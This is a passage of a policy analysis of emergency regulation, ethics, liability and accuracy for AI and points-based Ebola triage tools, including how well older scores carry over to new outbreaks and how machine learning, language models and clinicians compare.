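Language models raise further questions that FDA has not settled. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A chatbot that advises a nurse on whom to isolate might act with little independence but could do great harm. The paper is not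 yet a rule. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments.

Under the exemption, the developer of a simple score may not have to show FDA any evidence, even though the developer of an opaque model has to show that it may be effective. Simple scores are easier to check, which is a good reason to regulate them more lightly, but Ardiet's symptom score had an AUC of only 0.68 and would still be used to decide where some patients sleep. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, has proposed a middle course in which Congress would write separate rules for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). Similar rules might suit outbreak tools, since researchers develop so many of them.

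### The EU's AI Act

The EU instead regulates AI by use. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight, and they must complete a formal assessment before the system goes on the market.

Article 46 of the Act lets a national authority allow a system into use for a limited period, to protect people's life and health, while its developer completes the assessment. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's main requirements. The exception postpones the formal procedure without lowering the standard, so it is much stricter than "may be effective". If the software also falls under EU medical-device law, the exceptions in that law may apply instead.

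The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since changed the timetable. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal set December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as triage. The Act mainly governs systems sold or used in the EU, so it would not protect a patient in Ituri even if a European company had built the tool.

### WHO's ethical conditions, applied to a triage model

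In 2014, when Ebola had no proven treatment, a WHO panel concluded that doctors could ethically offer unproven ones under certain conditions. WHO set out the conditions for this "monitored emergency use" in its 2016 guidance on ethics in outbreaks. There must be no proven treatment and no way to start a trial immediately. Early evidence must suggest that the benefits outweigh the risks. National authorities and an ethics committee must approve, the patient must consent, and staff must monitor the results and share them promptly. WHO had drugs in mind, and some of the conditions fit a triage model better than others.

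The condition about trials is the hardest to meet. Staff can test a model by recording its predictions without acting on them and comparing them with later test results, as Ardiet's team did, whereas doctors have to give a drug to someone to learn whether it works. Testing a model this way exposes patients to very little risk and can start on the first day. As long as test results eventually come back, using a new model to decide whom to isolate is hard to justify before a few weeks of such data exist. Even the outbreak's unproven vaccines are going through a trial. In November 2026, expert groups recommended adding two of these vaccines to a trial already running in the country, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026).

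An ethics committee would have to review how the model will be used as well as the model itself, because a model that is harmless when used to order a queue can be dangerous when used to decide who is sent home. The committee needs to know the cut-off, what will happen to patients on either side of it, and how many infected people the developers expect the model to miss. It should also approve any later change to these, because lowering the cut-off takes only a few seconds but can fill an isolation ward.

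Consent also works differently for triage than for experimental drugs. A patient who refuses an experimental drug can still receive ordinary care, but if a patient refuses to be scored by a model, staff must still decide where to send them by some other method. The decision also affects other people, because an infected patient may infect them. Individual consent to triage is therefore probably unworkable. Staff can still explain in the local language that a score is being tried out, and let patients or relatives ask a clinician to reconsider the result. They can ask separately for consent to use the patient's records in research, and a refusal should not affect care.

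Those records can be sensitive because the most useful questions in Ebola triage concern contact with sick people, funerals and traditional healers, and the answers can expose other people to blame. Patients who fear that will stop answering honestly, making the model less accurate. Good monitoring requires linking each score to a later test result, which usually means keeping names or some other identifier. For the armband, FDA told workplaces and schools to record the names of the employees and students they screened, along with any same-day PCR results. In an Ebola outbreak, it would be safer for the treatment centre to keep the names and give researchers only coded records, with a written ban on using them for policing or employment.

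Data ownership also needs to be settled. During the West African epidemic, some of the materials manufacturers needed to validate tests lacked ethical clearance, and patient records used for models could have the same problem. Congolese patients and clinics would supply the data that make a model valuable. It would be fair for the health ministry to control access to the data, and to require developers to share the results and let the country keep using the model after the outbreak.

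People who neither built nor chose the tool should monitor it. A week after the authorisation, CLEW Medical asked FDA to correct CLEWICU's accuracy tables because of errors in its validation testing. FDA (2020) approved the corrections on 30 June, so the official documents contained wrong figures for five weeks. The company deserves credit for reporting the errors, but a less honest developer might not have done so. An independent group with access to the raw data and the power to stop the tool's use would not have to rely on the developer's honesty.

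### Who answers for a missed case

The US authorisations divided the duties but did not settle who is to blame for an error. Manufacturers had to report harmful events to FDA, and hospitals had to train their staff. FDA stated that COViage must not be the sole basis for decisions about a patient. This effectively makes the clinician responsible for noticing when the software is wrong, which is reasonable in a hospital with monitors and laboratory results. It is less reasonable at the gate of an Ebola treatment centre, where a nurse may know nothing about the patient beyond what the model has already used.

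In the US, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act also lets the health secretary protect those who make, distribute or use emergency products from most legal claims, except for wilful misconduct. In 2026, HHS, the US health department, granted this protection for products against Andes virus, which causes a severe lung disease. The protection makes companies and clinics more willing to help in an emergency, but it leaves patients who are harmed with fewer ways to get compensation. It covers claims under US law, so it would not decide who is liable in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

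A sensible principle is that whoever controls a source of error should answer for it. The tool in the earlier example misses 20 of 200 infected patients even when everyone uses it correctly. Those misses result from the choice of tool and cut-off, so the ministry that approved both should answer for them, not the nurse. The developer should answer for faulty software and false accuracy figures. If an aid organisation runs the treatment centre, it should answer for poor training and for using the tool on patients it was not designed for. A clinician would be responsible for asking the questions carefully and acting on obvious warning signs that the tool ignores.

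Before the first patient arrives, the developer, the ministry and the aid organisation should agree in writing who is responsible if the tool contributes to a death. Otherwise, the developer can cite the warning on the label, the ministry can blame the aid organisation, and the aid organisation can blame its nurse.

### Whether the promised evidence arrives

The main objection to provisional use is that it tends to become permanent. Once a tool is in use, its manufacturer has little reason to pay for a study that might show it doesn't work, and staff get used to having it.

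The COVID-19 devices partly bear this out. FDA did not require a new accuracy study for CLEWICU or COViage, so no evidence was promised. The US public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the authorisations depended on a separate declaration and continued. FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* lists all three devices, and FDA says existing authorisations for COVID-19 devices were still in effect in August 2026. Respiratory Therapy reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, had decided in June to end the declaration, saying this would show that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted". The authorisations will lapse on 26 December 2026, six years and seven months after FDA issued the one for CLEWICU. Even then, FDA does not intend to object if a manufacturer continues to distribute a device, provided FDA has accepted its application for ordinary approval and not yet decided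 on it.

CLEWICU is also the best counterexample, because it shows that emergency use can lead to a full review. In 2021 it became the first device of its kind to get ordinary FDA clearance, according to MedTech Innovator's *CLEW Medical Scores FDA Clearance for Next-Gen AI-Powered Patient Deterioration Prediction*, and the FDA later cleared another version (FDA, 2024). But the clearance BioWorld reported was for predicting unstable circulation, while the emergency authorisation also covered respiratory failure.

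FDA did require new evidence for the armband. The manufacturer had to compare 100 consecutive red-light results and 1,000 consecutive green-light results with same-day PCR tests, and report to FDA after 6, 9 and 12 months. Testing people with green lights was essential because it was the only way to find infected people the device had missed. The earlier school study included only seven infected people. The armband flagged all seven, but that result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 59%.

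The new study would still have left a lot of uncertainty about sensitivity where infection was rare. In the hospital study, sensitivity was 98.6% and specificity 94.5%. At those rates, if 1% of the people screened were infected, about 15 of the 100 red lights would be correct, and the 1,000 green lights would most likely include no infected people. But finding none would be compatible with a true sensitivity of about 74%, because there would be roughly 14 or 15 green lights for every red one, so even a low rate of infection among people with green lights could mean many missed cases. FDA required the company to submit the results to the agency but did not require it to publish them.

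Deadlines set in months don't suit a fast epidemic. Confirmed Ebola cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose about a hundredfold between late May and early December 2026, so a first report after six months would have come too late for most of those patients. Deadlines based on the number of patients would be better. A ministry could let the permission expire once 100 infected patients have been scored and tested, unless an independent group has reviewed the results and renewed it.

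Suppose the developer claims 90% sensitivity, and the ministry decides in advance to withdraw the tool if it misses 17 or more of those 100 infected patients. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the chance of withdrawal is about 2%. If it is 75%, the chance is about 98%. This works only if patients whom the tool does not flag also get a confirmatory test. The permission should end sooner if testing becomes fast enough that staff no longer need the tool.

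Regulators can act when a product goes wrong. In May 2024, FDA told people to stop using two COVID-19 tests from Cue Health because of the risk of false results. *FDA revokes EUA for Cue Health's Covid-19 tests* (Deswal, 2024) reports that the company had changed the tests without permission. Cue Health later stopped making them and asked FDA to revoke the authorisation. In its reply, FDA noted that the remaining cartridges of one test were already unusable because they needed a phone app that was no longer active. A ministry could require a similar off switch in any triage app, provided it also works on phones that are rarely online. A points score on a clinic wall can't be switched off, so it should at least carry a printed expiry date.

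## Whether accuracy carries over from one outbreak to the next

When an outbreak begins, the only triage tools available are those that researchers built during earlier ones. Their value depends on how accurate they remain when the place, the patients and sometimes the virus change. Several teams have tested older Ebola scores on new patients. One score lost no accuracy, and another did little better than chance.

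### The Ebola scores and their later tests

Levine, Shetty and colleagues (2015), in *Derivation and Internal Validation of the Ebola Prediction Score*, built a score from the records of 382 patients with suspected Ebola in Bong County, Liberia, 160 of whom were infected. The score adds 2 points for contact with a sick person, 1.5 for diarrhoea, and 1 each for loss of appetite, muscle pain and difficulty swallowing, and subtracts 1 for abdominal pain. Its AUC was 0.75. Hartley, Young and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Ebola infection*, applied the score to 566 patients in Port Loko, Sierra Leone, and found an AUC of 0.77. They also built a score to distinguish Ebola from malaria, which had an AUC of 0.89.

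Levine's score therefore stayed accurate in a second country, though both groups of patients belonged to the same epidemic. Another score from that epidemic was much less accurate when used in a different country. Oza, Sesay and colleagues (2017), in *Symptom- and Laboratory-Based Ebola Risk Scores to Differentiate Likely Ebola Infections*, studied 424 patients at Kerry Town, Sierra Leone. Their six-symptom score had an AUC of 0.83, or 0.90 with four blood tests added. Ingelbeen, De Weggheleire and colleagues (2018), in *Symptom-Based Ebola Risk Score for Ebola Virus Disease, Conakry, Guinea*, tried the symptom version on 2,311 patients in the Guinean capital, 805 of them infected, and found an AUC of 0.58.

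Overfitting probably explains little of that fall. Oza and colleagues had already corrected for it by repeating the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of their patients, and the correction was only about 0.01. But resampling the same patients can't show how patients elsewhere will differ. In Kerry Town, the score put 72% of infected patients in the high-risk group and 43% of uninfected patients in the low-risk group. In Conakry, the figures were 46% and 43%. Uninfected patients were about as likely to score low in both places, so most of the fall seems to have come from infected patients scoring lower in Conakry.

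A score for predicting Ebola in children was less accurate in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) than in West Africa, where it was developed. Genisca and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Prediction Score for Pediatric Patients with Suspected Ebola Virus Disease*, built it from 521 patients under 18 in Liberia and Sierra Leone, using only contact history, bleeding and abdominal pain. Its AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.56 for WHO's criteria. In 1,336 children at a treatment centre in Mangina, DRC, its AUC was 0.70, and WHO's criteria did about as well. The score was still simpler to use, with three items instead of twelve.

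Ardiet and colleagues tried three of the West African scores on the 14,346 Congolese patients they used to test their own algorithm. The share of patients infected rose with Levine's and Hartley's scores, but not with Oza's. The highest totals on those first two scores were useful signs of Ebola in people who came on the third day of illness or later, but not in those who came earlier. The researchers did not compare AUCs, because their algorithm puts anyone with a priority sign in the high-risk group whatever the score.

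Scores built in the DRC have had little testing outside the outbreak they came from. Ardiet's team tried its algorithm on 446 patients in a later outbreak, in Equateur province, but its two clinic studies found only eight infected people in total. Yango and colleagues developed a score from 3,698 patients in Beni, 571 of whom had Ebola, and tested it on the 10,432 patients from Butembo that Tshomba's group had used. Both towns are in North Kivu. The AUC hardly changed, but Yango and colleagues say that a test in the same country and the same wave of Ebola can't show how well the score would work elsewhere.

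| Score | Development patients | AUC | New patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | 382, Liberia | 0.75 | 566, Sierra Leone | 0.77 |
| Hartley | 566, Sierra Leone | 0.89 | 14,346, DRC | not compared |
| Oza, symptoms only | 424, Sierra Leone | 0.83 | 2,311, Guinea | 0.58 |
| Genisca, children | 521, Liberia and Sierra Leone | 0.87 | 1,336, DRC | 0.70 |
| Yango | 3,698, Beni, DRC | 0.764 | 10,432, Butembo, DRC | 0.766 |

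In these results, scores did not reliably lose more accuracy when they were used farther away or later. Oza's score lost far more accuracy between two neighbouring countries in one epidemic than the children's score lost between West Africa and the DRC several years later.

### Why a score loses accuracy

If nothing else about the patients changes, a change in prevalence alters the predictive values but not the AUC. Prevalence among the children was 23% in West Africa and 6% in the DRC, which helps explain why so few of the flagged Congolese children were infected, but not why the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

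A different mix of other illnesses can reduce the AUC, because a symptom is informative only if it is more or less common in Ebola than in the other illnesses seen at the clinic. In Port Loko, 35% of the patients tested for malaria had it, and malaria was about twice as common in people without Ebola as in people with Ebola. Muscle pain was evidence against Ebola there, so Hartley's score deducts points for it, while Levine's adds one. The next table shows whether each score treats a finding as evidence for or against Ebola. Its last column gives the factor by which the same finding multiplied the odds of Ebola in Beni.

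| Finding | Levine | Hartley | Oza | Factor in Beni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a sick person | for | for | not considered | 3.7 |
| Diarrhoea | for | for | for | 1.0 |
| Muscle pain | for | against | left out | 1.3 |
| Loss of appetite | for | left out | against | 1.1 |
| Abdominal pain | against | left out | left out | 0.8 |

Of the findings in the table, only contact was strongly informative in Beni. Diarrhoea, which counts as a sign of Ebola in all three West African scores, was almost uninformative there. Oza's score may have done so badly in Conakry partly because it leaves out contact history, which Ingelbeen and colleagues argue prediction models need to include.

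Patients also reach treatment centres by different routes and at different stages of illness. In Kerry Town, 96% of infected patients came by ambulance, compared with 55% of uninfected patients. Some infected patients already had a positive test from another centre, while patients without one needed enough symptoms to meet the admission criteria. That may be why fever, headache, joint pain and loss of appetite were all more common in uninfected patients, and why Oza and colleagues' Ebola score subtracts points for headache and loss of appetite. Those deductions would make little sense in a clinic where all patients arrive untested.

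Hartley's score also depends on timing, since it gives points for arriving between the fourth and ninth day of illness. If a response team persuades people to come on the second day, infected patients lose those points and the score becomes less accurate.

Staff may also record the same patient differently. In Port Loko, clinicians measured fever with a thermal sensor and looked for bleeding themselves, but in Conakry all symptoms were self-reported. The children's score treats an unknown contact history as a warning sign, because in West Africa children with an unknown history had 6.6 times the odds of infection of those with no contact. Only 11% of the West African children had an unknown history. In Mangina 68% did, so most children got the points and the item did little to separate infected children from uninfected ones. But removing it only raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.71, so it can't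 be the main reason for the fall.

The score's omission of fever may be another part of the explanation. In Mangina, according to Genisca and colleagues, 86% of the 84 infected children had a fever, compared with 60% of the others, so the odds of infection were about four times as high for children with a fever as for those without. In West Africa, where more of the children had a fever, it was not significantly associated with Ebola, so the score leaves it out.

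Missing answers can change how a cut-off performs even when the score still ranks patients well. At the lowest useful cut-off of Yango's score, sensitivity was about 81% in both towns, but specificity fell from 53.6% in Beni to 41.4% in Butembo. A patient falls below that cut-off only if staff recorded "no" for both weakness and contact, and a blank counts as 0 instead of −1. A centre that leaves more blanks will therefore flag more people. At the next cut-off up, sensitivity and specificity were both higher in Butembo than in Beni, so worse performance at one cut-off doesn't necessarily mean the whole score has failed.

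### A model built from expert opinion

A model can also be built from experts' estimates instead of old patient records. These estimates could be ready on the first day of an outbreak, even for a virus that has left few records. *Validation of a Bayesian Ebola Diagnostic Model* (Kebela, Kyloka and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model. Experts with experience of Ebola in West Africa and the DRC estimated the odds that a suspected case has Ebola, and how much each of seven groups of findings should change those odds. The groups include bleeding, digestive symptoms, pain and contact history. The model multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio for the patient's findings and flags anyone whose probability of Ebola reaches the cut-off.

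Kebela and colleagues applied it to 450 patients from the 2018–2020 outbreak, 346 of whom were infected. The model flagged 285 of the infected and 69 of the 104 uninfected, a sensitivity of 82.4% and a specificity of 33.7%. A flag multiplied the odds of Ebola by only 1.24. If 20% of suspects were infected, a flag would raise a patient's chance of having Ebola to about 24%, and no flag would lower it to about 12%. The model classified 71.1% of patients correctly, but labeling every patient as infected would have been correct for 76.9%.

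Bleeding caused the most error. The experts gave it great weight as a sign of Ebola, but it was present in 13% of infected patients and 41% of uninfected ones. One reason may be that they grouped many kinds of bleeding under a single weight, which can't be right for all of them. In Beni, the odds of Ebola were about 4 times as high in patients with bleeding gums and twice as high in those vomiting blood, but only about a quarter as high in patients with vaginal bleeding and in those coughing up blood.

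Another likely reason is that bleeding helps a person qualify as a suspected case. Suppose that 100 people in a district have Ebola and 900 have other illnesses. Bleeding affects 10% of those with Ebola and 5% of the others, so it doubles the odds of Ebola. Whether or not they bleed, 70% of those with Ebola and 5% of the others have had contact with a known patient. If staff register only people with bleeding or a contact, they will register 73 infected people, 10 of them bleeding, and 88 uninfected people, 45 of them bleeding. Among these suspects, bleeding affects 14% of the infected and 51% of the uninfected, so it now divides the odds of Ebola by almost four. The experts could therefore have been right that bleeding makes Ebola more likely among sick people in general, even though it makes Ebola less likely among suspects. For the same reason, a score can fail just because officials have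 changed the case definition.

The sample was unusual, though. About 77% of the 450 patients had Ebola, compared with 2% to 15% in the other Congolese datasets from the same outbreak. Contact with an Ebola patient was equally common among infected and uninfected people, at 69%, whereas in the records Ardiet and colleagues used to build their algorithm, it was 65% among infected people and 16% among uninfected people. The 104 uninfected patients don't look like the people who usually fill an isolation ward, so the model might do better or worse on a normal group of suspected cases. Kebela and colleagues also acknowledge that this was not a true external validation, because the patients came from an outbreak in which the experts had worked.

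The results depended heavily on the cut-off. The 82.4% and 33.7% come from a cut-off of 0.88. At 0.903, the model flagged 38% of infected patients and 1% of uninfected ones, so a flag would be very strong evidence of infection. The researchers found the 0.903 cut-off by searching the same 450 patients, so it would have to be checked on other patients.

### Tuberculosis across two countries

The results for tuberculosis are more encouraging, probably because the researchers collected the data the same way in both countries. *Cross-cohort TB classification using clinical data gathered in Uganda and South Africa* (Jansen van Vüren, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used data on 374 Ugandan and 347 South African patients from a single study. All had gone to a clinic after coughing for at least two weeks, and staff recorded the same 28 items for each. The researchers trained models on one country's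 patients and tested them, unchanged, on the other's.

Logistic regression with a selected set of items had an AUC of 0.87 in South Africa and 0.80 when applied in Uganda. In the opposite direction, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.84. In both countries, the selection procedure first picked C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that a clinic can measure with a quick blood test. A measured quantity may carry over better than a symptom that depends on how someone asks the question. But measurements don't always carry over well. Jansen van Vüren and colleagues cite models that detect TB from cough recordings, whose AUC fell from 0.74 to between 0.48 and 0.62 in patients from Peru.

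The cut-offs carried over less well than the ranking. The researchers set each one to give 90% sensitivity in the country where they trained the model, in line with WHO's minimum for the first of two screening tests. Sensitivity was 81% when the model trained in South Africa was tested in Uganda, and 86% when the model trained in Uganda was tested in South Africa. Both fell short of 90%, although specificity was above the required 60%.

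With all 28 items, the results were more erratic. The model trained in South Africa had 97% sensitivity and 23% specificity in Uganda, while the one trained in Uganda had 71% sensitivity and 85% specificity in South Africa. The second model's AUC in South Africa was 0.85, slightly higher than in Uganda, so a team that looked only at AUC would have seen no problem, even though the model missed 29% of the TB patients there.

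### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match local infection rates. The simplest kind multiplies or divides every patient's odds by the same number, such as dividing by six when a model moves from Ituri to North Kivu. To find that number, researchers take a sample of local patients with known test results and adjust the odds until the average predicted probability equals the share of the sample who are infected.

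The correction can be large, as it is for the expert model. The experts put the starting odds of Ebola at 2.18, a probability of 69%. Among Ardiet's test patients, 2.2% were infected, so the odds there were about 97 times lower. If the model gives a patient an 88% chance of Ebola, dividing the odds by 97 lowers that chance to 7%.

Even 7% would probably be too high. If a flag multiplied the odds by only 1.24, as it did in the 450 patients, 2.7% of flagged patients would be infected. Changing the starting odds can't correct this, because the model also gives the symptoms too much weight. A second adjustment, to the slope, shrinks all the predictions towards the average. It needs more local data, since researchers have to estimate two numbers instead of one.

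Neither adjustment changes how a model ranks patients, so Oza's score would still have an AUC of 0.58 in Conakry however well it was recalibrated. Its probabilities would match actual rates more closely, but most would be close to the local average and of little help to staff deciding between two patients. A new cut-off could bring the TB models back to 90% sensitivity, with some loss of specificity, but it wouldn't make them better at telling patients apart.

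To improve the ranking, researchers have to change the weights or add new items. When Kebela and colleagues kept the same seven groups of findings but fitted the weights to data from the 450 patients, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. They measured this on the same patients they had used to set the weights, so the true gain is probably smaller. They also aimed for at least 20 infected patients per group of findings, or 140 in all, which nobody has at the start of an outbreak.

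Recalibration can even make decisions more dangerous if staff leave the rest of the system unchanged. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this with lung cancer patients in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. Their models predicted who would die within two years, and the system either released a patient without human review or sent the case to a person. The researchers then applied the system to a group of 123 patients, 28 of whom died within two years, a lower death rate than in the original data.

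A model that used clinical data initially sent every patient to human review. After the researchers corrected for prevalence, it sent only 42.5%, but it released 39% of the patients who went on to die. The smaller review load would look like a success to a busy hospital, and the standard safety measure barely changed, falling from 91.7% to 91.0%. That measure is the share of all patients whose true outcome is among those the system lists as possible. Because most patients survive, errors on the few who die have little effect on it. The correction made no difference to a second model, which used features of the scans, because that model was already releasing about 41% of those who died.

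Overall accuracy figures could be even more misleading for Ebola, because often few suspects are infected. A triage team therefore needs to know what share of infected patients it releases.

Li and colleagues also tried setting a separate cut-off for the patients who died. The share of them released fell to 1.7%, but 95.6% of all patients then needed review, mostly because there were too few deaths to set the cut-off well. By their formula, a target of missing no more than 10% requires at least nine such patients in the sample used to set the cut-off, and a target of 5% requires 19. At 2.2% prevalence, finding 19 infected people takes about 860 suspected cases. The study was small and did not involve an infectious disease, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that sets its cut-offs this way.

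### A different virus

Bundibugyo virus is the hardest case because the virus itself differs, along with everything else that changes between outbreaks. There appears to be no published test of any diagnostic triage score on Bundibugyo patients, whether from the 2007 outbreak in Uganda, the 2012 outbreak in the DRC or the current one. *From Risk Score to Field Action* (2026) presents a framework for ranking health zones, not patients. *Estimating the effectiveness of syndromic screening at airports for Bundibugyo ebolavirus disease* was written before patient-level data from the 2026 outbreak were available, and it uses the timing of the illness from the 2007 and 2012 outbreaks.

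The published weights suggest what could go wrong. On Oza's score, a patient with only the typical early symptoms (fever, headache and weakness) gets −1 for the headache and nothing for the other two, which counts as low risk. On Ardiet's score, the points for weakness and headache cancel out, and the same patient counts as intermediate risk unless they also have a priority sign.

Kebela and colleagues cite a study of patients from the 2012 outbreak in the town of Isiro. At the treatment centre, 82% had lost their appetite and 71% had muscle pain, though judging by the percentages, the group was probably only about 17 people. Levine's score adds a point for each of these symptoms, Oza's deducts one for loss of appetite, and Hartley's deducts points for muscle pain. Whether each symptom should add or deduct points depends on how common it was in suspects who turned out not to have the virus.

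Contact history is the item most likely to carry over, since people catch both viruses from the body fluids of the sick and the dead. But it helps only when patients know about their contacts and report them.

Ingelbeen and colleagues argued in 2018 that machines able to confirm Ebola within 90 minutes would spare staff from classifying patients by symptoms while waiting for a result. Bunia had such a machine, but its cartridge could not detect the virus causing the outbreak. When a pathogen is new, the laboratory test and the scores developed in earlier outbreaks can fail at the same time.

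### What would settle the question

The current outbreak has more than enough patients to settle much of this. A research team would need the symptoms, exposures, day of illness and PCR result for each of a consecutive series of suspected cases, including those who tested negative. It could then run all the older scores on the same people, using the published cut-offs. The team should test the scores separately in early and late arrivals, and separately in Ituri and North Kivu, because prevalence and access to laboratories differ so much between the two provinces.

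The team should test each score in three versions: as published, with only the starting odds corrected, and with new weights. If correcting the starting odds makes the predicted probabilities accurate, then the change in prevalence was the main problem, and responders in a future outbreak could fix an old score within days. If only new weights help, the relationship between symptoms and infection has changed. The team could then compare infected patients from the old outbreak with uninfected patients from the new one, and the other way round, to find out why. A low AUC in only one of these comparisons would show which group had changed.

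Researchers with access to the 2007 and 2012 records could begin now, though those outbreaks were small and any estimate would be rough. For example, if Levine's score had an AUC of about 0.75 in Bundibugyo patients from both provinces, there would be a good case for using it to order the testing queue from the first day of the next outbreak, even one caused by another Ebola species. If most of the scores did as badly as Oza's in Conakry, staff would do better to start with careful questions about exposure and wait for a model fitted to the first hundred or so local cases.

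## Whether machine learning improves on clinicians and simple scores

A model fitted to the first hundred local cases is unnecessary if a nurse or a points score on a card sorts patients just as well, because the model then only adds cost and new ways to fail. To test this, researchers have to compare them on the same patients, with the same information, at the same moment. Few studies have done so, and some well-known results look quite different once one checks what the researchers compared.

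### The "Ebola look"

During the West African epidemic, many treatment centres put suspected cases in either a lower-risk "suspect" ward or a higher-risk "probable" ward until their test results came back. According to Hartley and colleagues, staff chose the ward by judging whether a patient had the "Ebola look", which was about as accurate as tossing a coin.

They cite two papers for this. O'Shea, Clay and colleagues, in *Diagnosis of febrile illnesses other than ebola virus disease*, describe the other illnesses that patients at one treatment unit turned out to have. Lado, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical features of patients isolated for suspected Ebola virus disease*, measured how well symptoms predicted the test result in 724 patients in Freetown. Neither abstract gives an accuracy for staff judgement. Lado's group did find that symptoms alone were a weak guide. Having at least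 three of six symptoms, such as confusion, hiccups and red eyes, raised the probability of Ebola 3.2-fold, but few infected patients had that many. (The 3.2 is presumably a likelihood ratio, because 64% of the patients were infected and a probability of 64% can't triple.)

*Assessment of the MSF Triage System, Separating Patients into Different Wards*, by Vogt, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, is the closest thing to a primary source. It compares the ward that staff chose with the later laboratory result for 433 patients in Kailahun, Sierra Leone. Staff put 70% of infected patients in the high-risk ward and 61% of uninfected patients in the lower-risk one. Assigning wards by coin toss would have averaged 50% on both, so the sorting was better than chance but still poor. Of the 179 patients in the lower-risk ward, 46% had Ebola, and the uninfected patients there slept alongside them.

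Staff did much better in the Port Loko cohort that Hartley and colleagues studied themselves, placing 89% of infected patients in the high-risk ward. Of all patients in that ward, 46% later tested negative, which implies that about 120 of the 408 uninfected patients were there and that specificity was about 71%.

| Who sorted the patients | Share infected | Sensitivity | Specificity | Factor by which a high-risk placement multiplies the odds |
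|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in Kailahun, July–September 2014 | 64% | 70% | 61% | 1.8 |
| Staff in Port Loko, December 2014–November 2015 | 28% | 89% | about 71% | 3.0 |
| A coin | any | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

The comparison with a coin may come from confusing accuracy with predictive value, since about half of the patients in Port Loko's high-risk ward were infected. If coin flips had decided who went there, only 28% would have been infected.

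It isn't clear why the two centres differed so much. Staff in Port Loko sorted patients by known exposure as well as appearance. Exposure was very informative there, since 60% of infected patients reported contact with a sick person, compared with 11% of the others. In Kailahun, near the height of the epidemic, contact may have been so common that it was less informative.

Port Loko also allows a rare comparison of staff and scores on the same patients. The AUC of a yes-or-no sorting is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so the staff's AUC was about 0.80. Levine's score had an AUC of 0.77, and asking only about contact had an AUC of about 0.74. Hartley's score had an AUC of 0.89, but Hartley and colleagues built it on these patients. They calculated that more than 40% of Levine's highest-risk group would still have been uninfected, an improvement of less than five percentage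 points on the staff's sorting.

The tool in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, is almost exactly as accurate as the staff in Port Loko. At 20% prevalence and a threshold of 10%, it gained the equivalent of 42 correct isolations per 1,000 suspected cases compared with isolating everybody. It would gain about 1 per 1,000 compared with staff who sort patients as well as those in Port Loko, and about 48 compared with staff who sort them as those in Kailahun did. So a developer who has not measured how well local staff sort patients can't know whether the tool is worth having.

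### Viral or not viral in Nigeria

*Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2025) compared machine learning, language models and clinicians on patients at four Nigerian hospitals. The data come from Sentinel, a West African programme that monitors dangerous pathogens. The models used information from the first visit, such as vital signs, symptoms, exposures and early laboratory values, to predict whether each patient's illness was viral.

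The researchers built and tested the models on only 1,829 of the dataset's 13,628 first encounters. Of these patients, 481 had a confirmed viral infection, and 674 had at least five negative virus tests and no positive one. The researchers randomly chose the other 674 from patients with malaria and no other confirmed infection. They trained the models on 80% of the patients and tested them on the remaining 20%, roughly 366 people.

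Two models that combine many decision trees did best. A random forest had an accuracy of 79% and an AUC of 0.84, and XGBoost had 81% and 0.85. Clinicians' recorded first guess was right for 54.8% of the test patients.

About 74% of the patients had no viral infection, so labelling every patient "non-viral" would be correct 74% of the time. The trees were only five to seven percentage points more accurate than that. Their AUCs are better evidence that they could distinguish viral from non-viral patients, because a rule that gives every patient the same label has an AUC of 0.5. But the test patients came from the same four hospitals as the training patients, so the result could partly reflect differences between hospitals. Luebbert and colleagues found that vital signs were the strongest predictors in the random forest, which is medically plausible.

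The 54.8% almost certainly underrates the clinicians, as the researchers say. It comes from an optional field where clinicians could write the diagnosis they most suspected at triage, and nobody asked them directly whether the illness was viral. A clinician who wrote "malaria" for every patient would have scored 74%. Either clinicians suspected viruses in many patients who had none, or the researchers counted blank or vague entries against them. The main text does not explain how such entries were handled.

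The definition of a viral case also made clinicians look less accurate than they were. It excluded people whose only virus was HIV, to focus on acute illness, but included hepatitis B, which was over-represented. Many people carry hepatitis B for years without symptoms. If a carrier came in with typhoid and the clinician wrote "typhoid", the scoring would count a correct diagnosis as a mistake. A model trained on these labels can learn to recognise likely carriers, which would raise its score without helping anyone decide whom to isolate.

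For the same reason, the study can't show how well any of the models would find Lassa fever or Ebola. The researchers also didn't test a points score or logistic regression. The trees did better than the clinicians' judgments, which were poorly recorded, but a simple score might have done as well as the trees.

### Language models on the same patients

Luebbert and colleagues gave the same task to four language models whose weights anyone can download: two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Given only the patient's record, none did better than random guessing. The instructions let the models answer "unknown" when the information was insufficient, but the models rarely did.

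The language models did better with extra context, which was a summary of 40 past cases, the random forest's prediction, or the test results of the 20 most similar past patients. But even when given the random forest's prediction, they were less accurate than the random forest, because they sometimes overrode it. Three of the four also did worse than a simple average of the 20 similar patients' results, and the fourth, the larger gpt-oss, matched it.

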